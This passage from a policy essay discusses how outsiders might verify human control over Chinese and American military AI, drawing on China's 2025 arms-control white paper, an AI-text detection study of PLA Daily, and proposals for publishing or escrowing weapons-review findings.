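PLA Daily had the highest share of any source in both 2025 and 2026. The slight fall between those years is not meaningful, because the margins of error (10 to 22 percent in 2025 and 9 to 21 percent in 2026) overlap almost completely. The jump after 2024 is much too large to be chance, if the detector works on this kind of Chinese prose. Pangram's makers report that it does, but it has had little independent testing. The company also helped pay for the study.

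It isn't certain whose use of AI the detector picked up. One of the PLA Daily articles it flagged was a Xinhua wire report about the attack on Iran, so Xinhua may have drafted it. Another told officers to stop combing through soldiers' social media posts for signs of trouble. An editor using a chatbot to polish a column like that is very different from a commander letting software choose a target, so the results are not evidence about human control.

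The method is more useful for detecting changes. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest running it every month on the same sources and using any change to decide where to look more closely, for example in procurement records or interviews. Researchers could track the PLA's wording about commanders in the same way. If articles that used to say "the commander decides" began to say "the commander supervises", specialists would want to investigate. The PLA could defeat this by keeping the old wording. Atkinson and O'Bryan also warn that such monitoring may lead to false accusations or contribute to an arms race. Their PLA Daily articles all came from the Internet Archive, because the newspaper doesn't reliably keep its old editions online.

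### China's case for saying less

China's government set out its view of transparency in the November 2025 white paper, its first on arms control in 20 years. It argues that nuclear transparency should build trust, be voluntary, and take account of each country's security, and that in present conditions "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance". It counts its promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the most practical form of transparency, and describes its nuclear policy as more stable and predictable than any other nuclear power's.

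The United States knows that British missiles could destroy New York but doesn't worry about them because it is confident of Britain's intentions. A full list of Chinese weapons would not by itself make Americans feel safe.

A second argument is that openness is riskier for the weaker side, which would explain why the government wants transparency to depend on each country's circumstances. A country with thousands of warheads can reveal where 50 of them are and still be sure it could retaliate, but a country with 200 can't. Fujimoto and Benz cite the political scientists Coe and Vaynman on the general problem that the information needed to check an agreement can also expose a state's weaknesses.

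The argument applies to drones too. If the PLA proved that a certain drone never attacks without approval, diplomats would be reassured, but the US Navy would also learn that it could make the drone harmless by jamming its radio.

On military AI, the white paper calls for keeping weapons under human control and making people ultimately responsible. It also calls for quality control, a system for responding to risks, and education in military ethics. It proposes no way for foreigners to check any of this. The same document supports a verified ban on biological weapons and an internationally verifiable treaty to end the production of nuclear material for bombs, so China doesn't reject all verification.

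Intentions are hard to see and can change. An insincere leader can state good intentions as easily as a sincere one, as in the first row of the calculation, and even a sincere leader can't bind his successor.

Weapons are also evidence of intentions. The University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the “new era”* points out that the white paper was Beijing's first statement of nuclear policy since outsiders discovered how fast its arsenal was growing. American estimates of that arsenal tripled between 2019 and 2025 while China's declared policy stayed the same, so knowing the policy didn't help anyone predict the growth. Rust's *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control* (2025) says that readers hoping for details of the arsenal might be disappointed, but that such openness "was never likely".

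Secrecy can also hurt the weaker side. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that policymakers who can't judge a rival's AI weapons may overestimate them to avoid spending too little. Their list of publicly documented systems includes 12 American ones, four of them in use, and three Chinese ones, all at the demonstration stage. An American planner could conclude either that China is behind or that it is hiding other systems, and a cautious planner will prepare for the second possibility.

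The weaker-side argument is strongest for facts an enemy could use at once, such as error rates, the positions of missiles, and what a drone does when its link fails. It is much weaker for general rules, because China could publish the questions its reviewers ask about a new weapon without helping anyone jam it. The argument will also become less convincing if the PLA catches up.

### The same obstacles in Washington

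Most of the difficulties in the hangar would also arise with American drones. Their software would be just as invisible from outside, technicians could change it just as quickly, and the Pentagon would be no more willing to let Chinese inspectors read it. Altmann quotes a US government commission on AI and national security, which found that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended looking for ways to make it verifiable.

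Politics adds to the problem. The US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and doubts about verification were a major issue when it rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999. Altmann notes that opponents of arms control have sometimes used such doubts as a pretext. The United States also rejected a draft agreement on verifying the biological weapons ban in 2001, and in November 2026 it opposed negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

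Outsiders still have more information in the American case. The directive is public, Congress can question officials, and reporters can publish what they learn. But the Defense Department doesn't have to list its uses of AI, and none of these sources would reveal a hidden mode in a drone. Strike records might be more sensitive for Washington than for Beijing, because American forces have carried out many remote-controlled strikes and would have more records to hand over.

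### Reviews that stay secret

China may already have experts who check whether a new weapon keeps a person in charge. A panel could have read the file on the imaginary drone, seen that nobody could recall it under jamming, and persuaded the navy to cancel it. That would be real restraint, and it might save lives. But a foreign government couldn't tell the cancelled drone from one that never worked, so it would have no reason to change its estimate from 50 percent. If Beijing merely announced that such a panel existed, that would be another promise that is easy to make.

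Outsiders could use the panel's work as evidence if they could see some of it. The standard is the easiest part to publish. If China announced that any drone must stop attacking when it loses contact, investigators could check the first wreck they recovered against that rule.

Publishing findings would help more. After the Senate rejected the test ban, the US government asked the National Academies to study the technical questions, which published reports in 2002 and 2012. The reports didn't persuade the Senate to ratify the treaty. But in 2026, when American officials accused China of muffling a nuclear test, anyone could use the 2012 report to work out how small such an explosion would look.

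Dissent among reviewers would be the most convincing thing for the government to publish, because it is embarrassing. For example, if three of nine reviewers had objected that a drone's operators had too little time to think, a government that meant to ignore the problem would be unlikely to want foreigners to know. After the purges, however, a Chinese expert might reasonably refuse to let his objection be published, even anonymously.

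Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers, military strategists and diplomats from rival countries to form networks that agree on how to judge such questions. Chinese members could contribute little about the PLA's reviews unless the PLA let them see the criteria.

As a compromise, a panel could use Altmann's codes, giving the code of its secret report to a trusted intermediary and releasing the report ten years later, when the weapon was obsolete. Foreigners could then confirm that the experts had written the warning at the time. The intermediary would have to count the codes, because a government could otherwise deposit one report in favour of the drone and one against it, and later release whichever looked better.
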